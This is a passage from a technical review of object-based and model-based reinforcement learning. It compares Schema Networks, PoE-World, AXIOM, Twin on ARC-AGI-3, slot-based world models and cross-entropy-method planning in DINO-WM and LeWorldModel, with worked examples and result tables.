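Rusu and colleagues prefer the variants built into Atari cartridges because researchers who design their own can bias a test without meaning to. Breakout has 24 built-in versions, which combine two paddle widths, three sets of rules and four options for the ball and wall. Only three of the 23 alternatives to the default keep its movement rules and visible objects: the narrower paddle, the timed game, and the two together. In the eight "Breakthru" versions the ball goes straight through the bricks, so a schema that predicts a rebound would be wrong. Other versions let the player steer the ball in flight or catch it, which gives the controls new effects. In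 others the wall is invisible, so a vision system would have no bricks to list. Even in the default game, the ball speeds up after twelve consecutive hits, a rule that the 2017 system couldn't express. Kansky and colleagues restricted entities to attributes that the agent can observe, and the screen doesn't show the hit count.

The agent would also fail if the scoring changed, because it learns rewards as schemas. In the half-negative test, hitting a yellow brick loses a point, as it did in training. If yellow bricks began to earn a point instead, the planner would keep avoiding them, even though it still predicted the ball's path accurately. Someone could correct the schema by hand, since Vicarious' *General Game Playing With Schema Networks* (2017) stresses that a person can read each schema and see what it implies. Neither publication tests such an edit.

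### Supplied objects and the choice of opponents

The most common objection is that the Schema Networks didn't learn to recognize objects from pixels, because Vicarious' software labeled every pixel with the object it belonged to. To address this, Kansky and colleagues gave A3C and the Progressive Networks the same kind of information in 34 extra image channels. Four marked the type of object and 30 marked the parts of the paddle. They left out the parts of the other objects, arguing that removing irrelevant inputs could only help the model-free agents. The Schema Networks, by contrast, had to learn that most brick attributes didn't matter.

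The extra channels helped A3C with the raised paddle and in juggling, though the scores vary too widely to say by how much. They made no difference on the random target or the middle wall, the two variants that demand deliberate aiming. Vicarious called the overall gain minor and argued that finding the objects in an Atari game is not a hard vision problem. A later paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, supports the claim that the gain is minor. In its HackAtari tests, object information protected model-free agents mainly against changes in appearance.

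The object list alone doesn't explain Schema Networks' advantage. The advantage could come from having a dynamics model, from the logical form of that model, or from the backward planner. The experiment can't separate the three because it included no agent with a neural dynamics model. Kansky and colleagues discuss two neural networks that predict how objects move, the Interaction Network and the Neural Physics Engine, but note that nobody had yet used either in reinforcement learning.

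The table averages A3C's two best runs out of five but all five Schema Networks runs, an unusual choice that favours A3C. A fairer criticism is that A3C trained for only 200,000 frames on a simplified version of the game, whereas model-free agents often train on Atari games for tens or hundreds of millions. Perhaps an agent with far more training would have coped with the variants.

In *Toybox*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) rebuilt Breakout so that they could edit it at any moment, and trained a PPO agent on it for 50 million steps. They then launched the ball at 72 different angles, most of which the agent had never met in training. The agent usually did well, though it sometimes got stuck returning a vertical ball from the exact centre of the paddle without making progress. To test aiming, they picked each brick in turn and removed the others in its column, so that hitting it would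 open a tunnel to the space behind the wall. The agent didn't aim for that brick and sent the ball to the same few places however the bricks were arranged. A long-trained policy can therefore return balls from unfamiliar directions and still not aim at a new target, which is where Schema Networks had a clear lead in 2017.

### Space Invaders, Sokoban and a second implementation

Vicarious also tried the method on other games. Space Invaders needed new kinds of schema to predict that objects appear and disappear, since pressing the fire button creates a bullet. It also used a different planner, a forward search, which was enough because rewards in this game are easy to find by chance. The scores below are averages with their spreads, and the maximum in the original game is 50.

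| Variant | Random play | A3C | Schema Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | −8.65 ± 12.21 | 44.2 ± 11.60 | 46.5 ± 5.98 |
| One alien | 7.45 ± 6.49 | 6.94 ± 6.52 | 9.7 ± 4.21 |
| Two aliens | 0.58 ± 13.17 | 6.06 ± 9.68 | 10.7 ± 3.35 |
| Bunkers 3% higher | −9.19 ± 12.77 | 34.5 ± 17.64 | 45.4 ± 8.78 |

The variant with raised bunkers gives the clearest comparison, because A3C and Schema Networks scored similarly on the original game. Raising the bunkers by 3% lowered A3C's score by about ten points and Schema Networks' score by about one. The single-alien variant provides little evidence, because random play scored 7.45 on it, more than A3C.

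In Sokoban, the player pushes blocks onto targets, and rewards are so rare that random play seldom finds one. Vicarious trained a Schema Network on small puzzles and used the backward planner from Breakout to solve larger ones, including one designed to be hard for people. The company shows examples but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how often the method works.

The 2020 reimplementation by Gorodetskiy and colleagues is the most useful check on Schema Networks from outside Vicarious. Their Delta Schema Network predicts what changes between frames, using separate schemas for attributes that appear and attributes that vanish. It reads two frames at a time to detect which way the ball is moving. Like the original, it receives the object type of every pixel, and its Breakout has no randomness. It deletes any schema that makes a false prediction on new data.

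Independent researchers trained a Schema Network on ordinary Breakout and then added a second ball. Without further training, its average score was about the same as before. This confirms zero-shot transfer on one variant of their own, but not on the five from 2017. A DQN agent needed far more frames to match the model's score on the standard game, but they ran DQN only once.

The reimplementation also exposed a weakness in the planner. In some episodes the agent cleared part of the wall up to the top and then failed to finish the rest, because the remaining bricks were too far away for any reward to appear within the planning window. The model was accurate enough to play, but the agent had no value function with which to value positions whose rewards lay beyond that window.

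Schemas that wrongly depended on actions also caused problems. If several schemas in a chain each require a different key at the same moment, no plan can satisfy them all, even though the game requires no key. The planner therefore first tries to explain each event without an action, and replans the affected parts when two requirements clash. The search isn't exhaustive, and the paper reports only that it worked well in the experiments.

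### Determinism

Kansky and colleagues name the main limits of their method. States, actions and rewards are binary, the games are deterministic, and the agent is always certain which objects are present. They planned to extend the method to continuous and random environments.

The learner needs a deterministic game because it accepts only schemas with perfect precision. If the same row occurs twice with different outcomes, no schema can predict both, so Kansky and colleagues remove such contradictions from the data beforehand. Atari experiments often add randomness on purpose. Rusu and colleagues, for example, had the game repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of taking its new one. Pressing left would then sometimes fail to move the paddle left, and the learner would reject the rule "left moves the paddle left" unless the clean-up happened to discard the exceptions.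 Vicarious replied that researchers introduced this randomness to catch agents that memorise sequences of moves, which Schema Networks don't do. That addresses the concern about cheating, but the learner still couldn't use the data.

The planner has a similar problem. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper by a group that included two of the original team, proves that MAP inference, the method behind the Schema Network planner, gives the same answer as true planning when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, the two can differ, because MAP finds the single most probable successful future without adding the probabilities of the others that succeed. Suppose pressing left wins in any of three mutually exclusive outcomes, each with probability 0.3, while pressing right wins in only one, with probability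 0.4. Left wins 90% of the time, but MAP picks right because 0.4 is greater than 0.3.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues derived a planner without this flaw, called value belief propagation, and compared it with the usual methods on 5,000 small random problems. It did best when the dynamics were very random, and exact MAP did better when they were nearly deterministic, so the original choice of MAP suited Breakout. Replanning after each move, as Schema Networks do, reduces the flaw's effect but doesn't always remove it. In one problem they designed, an agent could give up some reward to make the game need fewer reactions to chance. A planner that fixes its actions in advance still did this, even when it replanned after each move, and earned 0.33. Value belief propagation left the game unpredictable, reacted to events as they happened, and earned 1.

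## Models built from objects and small programs

Kansky and colleagues' agent could juggle three balls without retraining because its rules applied to any ball, not just the one it had trained with. Other researchers have since written such rules as equations, probability distributions and, most recently, code that a language model generates.

Suppose a ball moves along a corridor of seven cells, one cell per step, and turns round at the ends. Its state is its cell and direction, so one ball has 7 × 2 = 14 possible states, and three balls together have 14³ = 2,744. A dynamics model that stores a next state for every arrangement of the whole corridor has to learn all 2,744 entries, even if it has already learned the 14 for one ball, because none of those describes a corridor with three balls. A model that stores a rule for "a ball" applies the same 14 entries to each of the three balls.

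This works only if the balls don't interact. If they bounce off one another, an agent trained with one ball has no experience of those collisions, so adding a ball also adds a rule. Adding objects changes only the layout if, and only if, training included every kind of pair that can interact.

### Object classes and game theories

Diuk, Cohen and Littman formalized the principle in *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2008). In an object-oriented Markov decision process, the state is a list of objects. Each belongs to a class, such as taxi, wall or passenger, and all objects of a class have the same attributes. The rules are written in terms of classes and the relations between them, not individual objects. In the paper's example, a taxi collects a passenger on a grid, and the rule for the up key is that the taxi moves up one cell unless it touches a wall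 above.

The learner finds such conditions by elimination. For example, the taxi might move up once with a wall to its right and once with nothing beside it. The condition for moving up must hold both times, so the learner discards the wall on the right and keeps "no wall above". The rule applies to a map of any size. The designer still has to choose the classes, attributes and relations, and the effects have to be deterministic.

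In 2021 Tsividis and colleagues extended the idea to whole games with EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent. Its model is a short program in a language for describing simple video games. The program specifies how each kind of object moves, what happens when two kinds collide, and what wins or loses the game. EMPA weighs candidate programs by how well they explain its observations, and seeks out collisions whose results it can't yet predict. On 90 Atari-style games it learned within minutes, about as fast as people, and handled new levels.

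However, Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *PoE-World* that systems of this type used restricted languages and did well on benchmarks that researchers had designed alongside those languages. An agent can't learn a rule that its language can't express.

Large language models removed that restriction, because they can write the rules in Python. WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) asks a language model for a single program that predicts the next state and the reward, plans with it, and sends mispredicted transitions back so the language model can repair the program. The program must reproduce the observed data, and among the programs that do, the agent prefers one in which it can reach a reward. WorldCoder worked in text games and grid worlds. But on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari exploration game, it produced a program of fewer than 100 lines that let the player fly around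 the map and included bullets that the game doesn't have.

### PoE-World: hundreds of weighted experts

PoE-World, short for "product of programmatic experts", divides the program into hundreds of small ones. Its input is a list of objects with their category, position and speed. Each expert covers one regularity, such as "if the player presses left on a platform, the player's horizontal speed becomes −2". For one attribute f of one object, the model combines the experts' predictions as

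p(f | history) = (1/Z) × ∏ᵢ pᵢ(f | history)^θᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that expert i gives to a value of f, θᵢ is that expert's weight, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The language model writes deterministic functions, and the system turns each into a probability distribution. The value that the function sets gets most of the probability, and the other values share the small remainder. If the function's condition doesn't hold, or the function doesn't set an attribute, the distribution over that attribute's values is uniform.

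In a made-up example, the player presses left while standing against a wall, and the player's horizontal speed can be −2, 0 or +2. The left-key expert gives a probability of 0.9 to −2 and 0.05 to each of the other speeds. A wall expert gives 0.9 to 0 and 0.05 to each of the others. The left-key expert has weight 1 and the wall expert has weight 2.

| Speed | Left-key expert | Wall expert, squared | Product | After rescaling |
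|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.9 | 0.0025 | 0.00225 | 5% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.0405 | 94% |
| +2 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.000125 | 0.3% |

At the wall, the model predicts that the player stays put. Away from the wall, the wall expert gives every speed the same probability, which cancels out in the rescaling, leaving the left-key expert's prediction of −2 unchanged. An expert therefore affects only the situations it applies to, and the system can add or delete one without rewriting the others.

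Learning starts from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames, which shows how things work and needn't show good play. The one for Montezuma's Revenge never earns a point. Learning then repeats these steps whenever new frames arrive:

1. The system turns a short stretch of play into text about one type of object, for instance that the player touched a ladder and that the player's vertical speed then became −4.
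2. A language model, GPT-4o, lists possible causes. The ladder may be responsible, or something else the player was touching.
3. A second prompt turns each cause into a Python function that changes one attribute. Ten modules write experts in parallel, each with its own focus, such as movement without any key press or the creation and deletion of objects.
4. An optimiser chooses the weights that make the observed frames most probable, with a penalty on large weights.
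5. The system deletes every expert whose weight is below 0.01.

The method tolerates bad guesses by the language model because a wrong explanation gives low probability to later frames, so its weight shrinks and it drops out. For Montezuma's Revenge, the surviving code is more than 4,000 lines long.

Every expert takes the full history of frames and actions as input, so a rule can depend on how long the player has been falling, which no single frame shows.

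The predictions remain fuzzy, so PoE-World also learns hard constraints, which are tests that a possible next state passes or fails. One learned test checks that the player's feet line up with the top of a conveyor belt, and another checks that the player's body lines up with the centre of a rope. The model gives probability 0 to any state that passes none of the tests. Piriyakulkij and colleagues require only one pass because Atari physics is odd. For example, a player climbing down a ladder can overlap the platform.

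The constraints barely changed the accuracy of single predictions, but they helped with long plans. In nine attempts on Montezuma's Revenge, the planner succeeded five times with the constraints and twice without them.

### The planner

The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge, a key, is at least 100 actions away. With eight possible actions per step, a direct search would have to cover 8¹⁰⁰ sequences. PoE-World's planner therefore searches at two levels. At the upper level, a state is defined by which object the player is touching. The planner links two such states if a low-level search inside the model finds a way from one to the other, then looks for the shortest chain of links to the key.

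At the lower level, the agent carries out one link at a time and replans when the current plan stops working. The low-level search repeats each key press for several steps and favours states where the player is closer to the target. If the agent can't follow a link in the real game, the system removes the link and corrects the model.

Someone has to supply the goal. The planner knows in advance that it should touch the key, and PoE-World doesn't learn reward functions.

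### Scores on the altered games

Piriyakulkij and colleagues built two variants from familiar parts. Pong-Alt overlays three games of Pong, so one paddle faces three opponents and three balls. Montezuma's Revenge-Alt stacks three copies of the lower part of the first room, two of them mirrored, and the player has to climb past several skulls. Pong scores are the player's points minus the opponents' when the game ends at 21. A score of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means the agent collected the first key.

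| Agent | Pong | Pong-Alt | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge-Alt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with PoE-World's planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |

PoE-World played Pong badly. It scored −12.33, which means losing by about 21 to 9, and PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. But its score dropped little when the number of balls and opponents tripled, so its rules for one ball evidently applied to three. For the variants, PPO trained on the original game for 20 million steps before training on the altered one, yet after 100,000 steps on Pong-Alt it was still close to random play.

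*PoE-World* describes this generalisation as zero-shot, which is only partly right. The model for each variant starts from the demonstration of the original game, with no demonstration of the variant. But the agent then plays the variant for up to 3,000 steps before evaluation, and the learning loop can revise the experts during that time. At three frames per step, that is only two and a half minutes of play.

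The perfect average scores of 100 on Montezuma's Revenge also need qualification, because individual attempts succeeded five times out of nine on the original and four out of nine on the variant. The planner involves chance, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran it three times from each starting model and counted the repeats as training. The averages presumably reflect the best of each set of three.

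Prediction accuracy is more direct evidence that the rules carry over, because it doesn't depend on the planner. On 1,000 frames of random play, the model correctly predicted 83% of the attributes of moving objects in Montezuma's Revenge-Alt and 76% in the original game. It predicted the whole next state correctly in 43% of frames in the Alt version and 31% in the original.

PoE-World gets object positions from OCAtari, a tool that reads them from the console's memory. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to repair OCAtari's object detection by hand for both games, and they give this as the reason for not running the full set of Atari games. The evidence therefore covers two games, with nearly perfect object detection in each.

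### Rules that fit for the wrong reason

Weights can remove an explanation that contradicts the data, but not one that fits by coincidence. The tool that Dillies and colleagues built shows how such coincidental fits arise even with access to a game's memory. It looks for short equations that link what is on the screen to the memory cells. In Pong, it might find that the ball's height equals the value of one cell minus 14. It then looks for an equation that updates that cell, finds that the game adds the value of a second cell (the ball's vertical speed) at each step, and puts the second cell on its list. The search continues until no new cells turn up, and a language model labels them.

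The tool made a mistake in Freeway similar to the one in Pong, where its equation ties the opponent's speed to the ball's. One memory cell in Freeway holds −1 throughout the game, and some cars move by −1 per update, so the tool used that cell as the cars' speed. The resulting equation predicts every recorded frame correctly, but writing another value into the cell doesn't change how the cars move.

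Dillies and colleagues found both errors by changing a memory cell and watching the screen, and they plan to build this check into the tool. An agent that only plays the game has fewer ways to test its rules. It can test rules about its own paddle by pressing keys, but it can't stop the opponent while the ball keeps moving. In the lazy-enemy variant of Pong, the opponent does stop while the ball moves, so the agent can see what happens, but it loses points while its model is wrong.

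### AXIOM and the question of what makes a kind

A rule about "balls" needs a way to decide what counts as a ball. *AXIOM* (2025), a system from the company VERSES, makes this decision explicit. It uses no neural networks. Its model consists of four mixture models, which explain data as coming from a number of clusters and can add clusters as they learn:

- The slot mixture model groups the pixels of each frame into objects with a position, colour and size.
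- The identity mixture model sorts the objects into types by colour and shape.
- The transition mixture model holds a collection of simple motion patterns, such as falling or sliding left, which all objects share.
- The recurrent mixture model selects the motion pattern for each object, and predicts the reward, from the object's type, the action, and the distance and type of the nearest other object.

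Because the interaction features describe the nearest neighbour, the rules need no extra inputs when more objects appear. Every 500 frames the system also tries to merge clusters, turning single events into general rules. For example, separate penalties for missed balls become one rule about the bottom of the screen. The agent plans by simulating sequences of actions and prefers those it predicts will yield reward or information.

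The tests used ten simple games, with 10,000 steps of play in each. AXIOM earned a higher average total reward than both DreamerV3 and BBF, a sample-efficient model-free agent, in six games. It matched the better of them in two games and earned less than the better one in the other two.

In the game Explode, the experimenters changed either the shape or the colour of every object at step 5,000. Changing the shape made little difference because the identity model still assigned the objects to their old types. Changing the colour led AXIOM to create new types, whose motion rules started out empty. The score dipped slightly until the agent had relearned the rules, even though the game's physics had not changed.

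Telling the agent in advance that colours might change solved the problem, because it then identified objects by shape alone and matched the recoloured ones to their old types. This fix requires someone to know which property is safe to ignore. In the Breakout test with penalty bricks, for example, colour could not be ignored because it determined whether hitting a brick gained or lost a point.

### ARC-AGI-3: unknown rules and unknown goals

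The designer gives PoE-World its goal, and AXIOM gets frequent rewards. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games by the ARC Prize Foundation, players are given neither the rules nor the goal, and have to work out by playing what the actions do and what completes a level. The public games, which date from March 2026, each have a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and four to six actions.

A game has between six and ten levels. They share their controls and broad mechanics but start from different layouts, so a good model of one level should apply to much of the next, though later levels also introduce new mechanics.

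The benchmark rewards finishing levels in few actions. If a person playing for the first time needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent scores (h/a)² on that level, capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 0.25, and it scores 0 on a level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, and the maximum for a game is 100. Thinking does not lower the score, which favours an agent that tries things out in a model before it acts.

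### Twin: a model in code that must replay the past

In *Twin* (Skoutnev, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes such a model while playing. The program has two functions. One takes a grid and an action and returns the next grid, and the other takes a grid and returns whether the level is complete. At the start of a game, the first function returns the grid unchanged.

Before each scored action, the surrounding software replays every recorded transition through the program. If the program gets even one cell of any frame wrong, the agent must repair the code before acting. A breadth-first search then uses the program to find the shortest route to the goal, and the agent plays that route one move at a time. It stops at the first frame that differs from the prediction, so a wrong rule wastes one action and produces a new example for the next repair.

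The agent also has to guess the goal, because it gets no reward until it completes the first level. When the program reproduces everything observed so far but the search finds no way to win, the software lists reachable states that look like progress, such as one where a colour has disappeared or a small region has changed all at once. The agent writes a goal function for the most promising state and plays towards it. If the level ends, the guess was right. If the agent reaches the state and nothing happens, the software permanently rules that state out.

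All the set-ups below used the same language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on the 25 public games with their 183 levels.

| Set-up | Score | Games cleared | Levels cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing directly | 7.8 | 1 | not reported |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without Twin's software | 61.1 | 13 | 148 |
| Prime Agent, which can rewrite its own prompts and tools | 78.3 | not reported | 164 |
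| Twin | 93.3 | 23 | 179 |

Twin's gain over Codex, from 61.1 to 93.3, doesn't isolate the value of the game model, because Codex also ran without the replay check, the search, the goal proposals and the stop at a wrong prediction. An explicit game model also isn't the only way to get a high score. Prime Agent doesn't require one and scored 95.5 with a different language model, Claude Opus 5. When both systems used the same language model, though, Twin scored 15 points higher.

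### Why the goal was harder than the rules

Skoutnev and colleagues conclude that modelling the rules was easier than they had expected and that finding the goal was harder. Judging by error rates, the opposite seems true. The agent's first guess at the goal was right on 156 of the 179 levels it cleared (87%), while the program predicted the complete next frame correctly in 79% of the situations it had not seen before.

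Errors about the rules are easier to correct than errors about the goal, because every action tests the rules, but only a completed level confirms the goal. In one of the two unfinished games, the program predicted 92% of frames exactly, but the agent still took 928 actions on the sixth level without finding out how to win. The other unfinished game has a hidden countdown, so every test of a guess used up some of the time left. The agent took 647 actions on its fourth level, and plain Codex did better there by trial and error.

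Goals can also fail to carry over from one level to the next. In a tile-matching game, the agent completed the first level and wrote a goal function that fitted the finished board. On the next level, the function returned success before the agent had made a move, because it encoded one particular solved board. The agent rewrote it as a condition on the tiles, and the function then correctly classified the new board as unsolved.

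The rules carried over better. Deliberate experiments made up 19% of the actions on first levels and 5% on second levels, so the agent already knew most of what it needed when it entered the second level. It still had to discover the layout, because rules can't supply a map. One game shows only about ten rows of a 28-row map, and the program predicted empty sky for every part the agent hadn't yet seen. Each new stretch took one exploratory action to reveal, after which the program stored it.

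The claim that the rules were easy also depends on the agent constantly repairing its program. Skoutnev and colleagues took each game's final program and went back to positions six moves before a level had ended. A search using the program found a way to finish 107 of 174 levels, while the same search in the real game found one for 159. They trace most of the gap to faults in the programs. In one game, the program replayed 712 of 713 recorded transitions correctly but predicted the outcomes of only 10% of untried actions correctly, so it had largely memorised the recorded transitions. The agent still cleared that game because it corrected the program as it played. A frozen copy would have been a poor basis for planning, and none of the scores in the table come from a frozen model.

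### Where learned object representations break

Objects were easy to identify in all of these systems. OCAtari reads them from the game's memory, AXIOM's games use single-colour shapes, and ARC-AGI-3 provides an exact grid. In more complex images, a neural network has to find the objects. The usual method represents an image with a fixed number of vectors, called slots, each meant to describe one object. A dynamics model then predicts how the slots change.

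Planning depends heavily on how well this division works. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* kept the dynamics model and planner the same and varied only the quality of the slots. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, success correlated strongly (0.96) with how cleanly the slots separated the objects, though the gains levelled off once separation was good. A better slot encoder raised success from 74.7% to 84.7%. In *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026) attribute their method's middling results in lifting and pushing a cube to the encoder, which sometimes put the cube and the background into one slot, where no rule about cubes can apply.

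Contact between objects causes a different problem. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, trained a model on seven combinations of shape and colour and tested it on two it hadn't seen. It predicted the new combinations about as well as DreamerV3. But policies trained in the model's imagination to lift a cube learned to reach for it and then failed to grasp it, and they did worse than DreamerV3's. The model's description of the cube began to shift up to ten frames before the robot arm touched it, while the real cube was still at rest. Ferraro and colleagues suspect that this drift misled the policies, but they didn't test this directly and ran each version only twice.

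Slots can also lose information about an object they have correctly found. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) studied questions about still images, not games, and compared each slot with a plain average of the original image features over the same region. For one method, a classifier identified the object's category 49% of the time from the slot and 61% from the average, and horizontal position was also easier to read from the average. Adding slots didn't close the gap. Another method showed almost no loss, so the loss depends on how the encoder works. This matters for dynamics models because a model that predicts motion from an imprecise position starts every rollout with an error.

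Even when the slots work, the advantage over models without objects can be small. In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, the pretrained image features that made models robust to changes in appearance did nearly as well without slots as with them. In *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov (2026) adapted EfficientZeroV2, which treats the scene as a whole, into an object-based agent that performed about as well as the original. Neither of their two tasks changed the game after training.

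Changing the number of objects has been tested least, although rules about kinds of objects should help most there. *GOLeWM* (2026) learns its slots and dynamics together and planned better with slots than with a single description of the whole scene. Its experiments fixed the number of slots for each task, and it leaves scenes with a varying number of objects to future work. Vakhitov and colleagues set the number of slots to the largest number of objects they expect, plus one for the background, and the computation their models need grows with the square of that number. An agent with four slots for a paddle, two balls and a background has no slot for a third ball, even if its rule for balls is correct.

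## Planning toward a new goal with an unchanged model

A planner for Breakout can try every move at each frame because there are only three. A simulated robot arm has infinitely many possible actions at every step, because each motor accepts any value within a range. Planners for physics-based control therefore draw random action sequences, run each one through the dynamics model, and draw the next batch close to the sequences that turned out best. They use the goal only to score the outcomes, so it can be changed without changing the model.

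The models in this section are neural networks that learn from pictures. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, known as the latent state. A predictor, which is the dynamics model, computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. The training data are recordings of pictures and actions, without any rewards. If z_t is the latent state at time t and a_t the action, training reduces

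‖ predictor(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1} ‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted and the actual next latent state. Like the table of counts in the first section, this formula contains no reward.

### The cross-entropy method

The usual guessing procedure is the cross-entropy method. Both Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, and Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use it, with a picture of the desired state as the goal. In pseudocode:

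```
centre = 0 and spread = 1 for every action in the plan
repeat I times:
    draw N action sequences of length H at random around the centre
    for each sequence:
        z = encoder(current picture)
        for each action a in the sequence:
            z = predictor(z, a)
        cost = squared distance between z and encoder(goal picture)
    keep the K sequences with the lowest cost
    centre, spread = mean and standard deviation of those K sequences
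carry out the first k actions of the centre sequence
take a new picture and start again from the top
```

The action sequences are drawn from a normal distribution. In Push-T, one of the test tasks, a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a given position. For this task, Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round, keep the best 30 and run 30 rounds. Each sequence has five model steps of five game actions each, so a plan reaches 25 actions ahead. One plan takes 300 × 30 × 5 = 45,000 predictions.

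The last two lines are the replanning step from the first section, and engineers call the whole loop model predictive control. Replanning corrects for the difference between what the model predicted and what happened. Zhou and colleagues compared it with letting the agent carry out its first plan to the end. Replanning raised the success rate from 80% to 98% in a maze, from 74% to 96% in a task with a wall and a door, and from 86% to 90% in Push-T.

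Since the predictor is a neural network, a planner can also calculate how a small change to each action would alter the cost, and repeatedly adjust the actions to reduce it. In *DINO-WM*, plain gradient descent had a 28% success rate on Push-T when the agent carried out the plan without replanning, against 86% for the cross-entropy method. In *LeWorldModel*, a better optimiser, Adam, came closer to the cross-entropy method, with 84% against 96%.

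### One round by hand

Suppose a puck slides along a line. Each action a changes its speed v, and the speed then changes its position x:

v′ = v + a and x′ = x + v′.

If the puck starts at rest at position 0, two actions a₁ and a₂ take it to position 2a₁ + a₂. Assume the model has learned this exactly. The goal is position 3, and the planner minimizes the squared distance from it. The planner draws six action sequences centred on 0 with a spread of 1.

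| Sequence | a₁ | a₂ | Predicted position | Cost, goal at 3 | Cost, goal at −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 7.84 | 10.24 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 31.36 |
| C | −0.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 | 16.81 | 3.61 |
| D | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.36 | 29.16 |
| E | −0.3 | −1.1 | −1.7 | 22.09 | 1.69 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.61 | 16.81 |

If the planner keeps the best two guesses, it keeps B and D. The new centre is their average, (0.9, 0.7), and the new spreads are 0.3 and 0.5. The centre sequence now takes the puck to 2.5 instead of 0. The next round's guesses will take the puck to around 2.5, give or take 0.8, so some should land it very close to 3.

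When the goal moves to −3, the guesses and the predicted positions stay the same, and only the cost column changes. C and E are now the best two, so the centre moves to (−0.55, −0.3) and the plan sends the puck left to −1.4.

In sequence B the puck passes position 2.6 at a speed of 1.4 and will overshoot. The cost doesn't include speed, so it doesn't favor braking until the planner replans and predicts that the puck will go too far.

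### Three ways to state a goal

A person can write the new goal as a reward function, and the planner then keeps the predicted sequences with the highest total reward. *Leveraging Jumpy Models for Planning and Fast Learning in Robotic Domains* (Zhang, Springenberg and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated robot arm that moves coloured objects. Its model predicts a state of 86 numbers taken directly from the simulator, so a reward function can refer to them. This is hard with a latent state learned from images, because nobody knows which of its numbers, if any, represents the height of a block.

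A reward predictor gets round that problem by learning the connection from examples. *JEPA-TTT*, the test-time training method from the first section, fits a small network to pairs of pictures and task scores:

minimise the average of ( reward predictor(encoder(picture)) − score )².

It then freezes this network and plans with it, so the agent needs no goal picture or rewards during play. That suits *JEPA-TTT*, which changes only the physics. If the goal changed, the frozen predictor would still direct the planner toward the old goal, as when the prize moved in the corridor.

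Someone therefore has to replace or refit the predictor. Refitting means scoring pictures for the new goal and minimising the same formula again, with the encoder and dynamics model frozen. The old recordings may be enough if someone can rescore them, but they have to include pictures in which the agent achieves the new goal or comes close. Otherwise the predictor has to extrapolate when it scores pictures of success.

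Refitting may not be enough if rewards also shaped the latent state. TD-MPC2, an agent that combines planning with a value function, learns its latent state partly by predicting rewards. Zhou and colleagues argue that this ties a world model to its task, since the latent state can leave out whatever didn't affect the reward. When they trained TD-MPC2 on recordings without rewards, it failed every attempt on all four tasks where they counted successes. It also did badly in the *stable-worldmodel* tests, where it scored 12% on Push-T, but the suspected cause there is that the planner picked actions unlike any in the recordings, for which the predictor was inaccurate.

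Planning toward a goal picture requires no rewards at any stage. The planner encodes the picture and prefers action sequences whose predicted final latent state is close to that encoding. But someone has to produce a picture of the finished state, and the picture specifies everything in view, including things that may not matter. In Zhou and colleagues' version of Push-T, both the block and the pusher have to end up in the right place. A single picture also can't express goals such as reaching a certain speed or scoring as many points as possible.

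| Statement of the goal | What it needs | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| Written reward function | A state whose numbers have known meanings | Rewriting the function |
| Reward predictor | Pictures with scores | New scores and refitting |
| Goal picture | An encoder in which distance reflects progress | A picture of the new finished state |

### Reaching new goals from recorded play

DINO-WM's encoder is DINOv2, a frozen vision network that was already trained on a very large collection of images. DINOv2 divides each picture into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. The predictor is a transformer, the type of network behind language models. It predicts all the patches of the next picture from up to three earlier pictures.

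Most of the training data came from random actions, but Zhou and colleagues made the Push-T recordings by replaying expert demonstrations with added noise. At test time, they gave the agent 50 pairs of starting states and goal pictures for each of four tasks. They compared DINO-WM with the world models from IRIS and DreamerV3, two agents that normally train a policy in imagination. They trained these models on the same recordings without rewards and planned with them directly. The table gives success rates in per cent.

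| World model | Maze | Wall with a door | Two-joint arm | Push-T | New wall and door positions | New block shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 74 | 4 | 18 | 32 | 6 | 14 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 | 76 | 18 |
| DINO-WM | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 | 82 | 34 |

The last two columns test changed games as well as new goals. For the walls, the model trained on many wall and door positions and was tested on unseen ones. Its 82% success rate shows fairly good transfer to new layouts, though DreamerV3 was close at 76%. For the blocks, it trained on four shapes and was tested on two new ones. Success was only 34%, down from 90%, but we can't attribute the whole drop to the new shapes, because the training recordings for this test contained random actions instead of replayed demonstrations.

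In another test, a robot arm had to sweep loose particles into a square, with fewer than half as many particles as in training. The average distance between the final arrangement and the target rose from 0.26 to 0.63. The best of the other models, IRIS, averaged 0.86.

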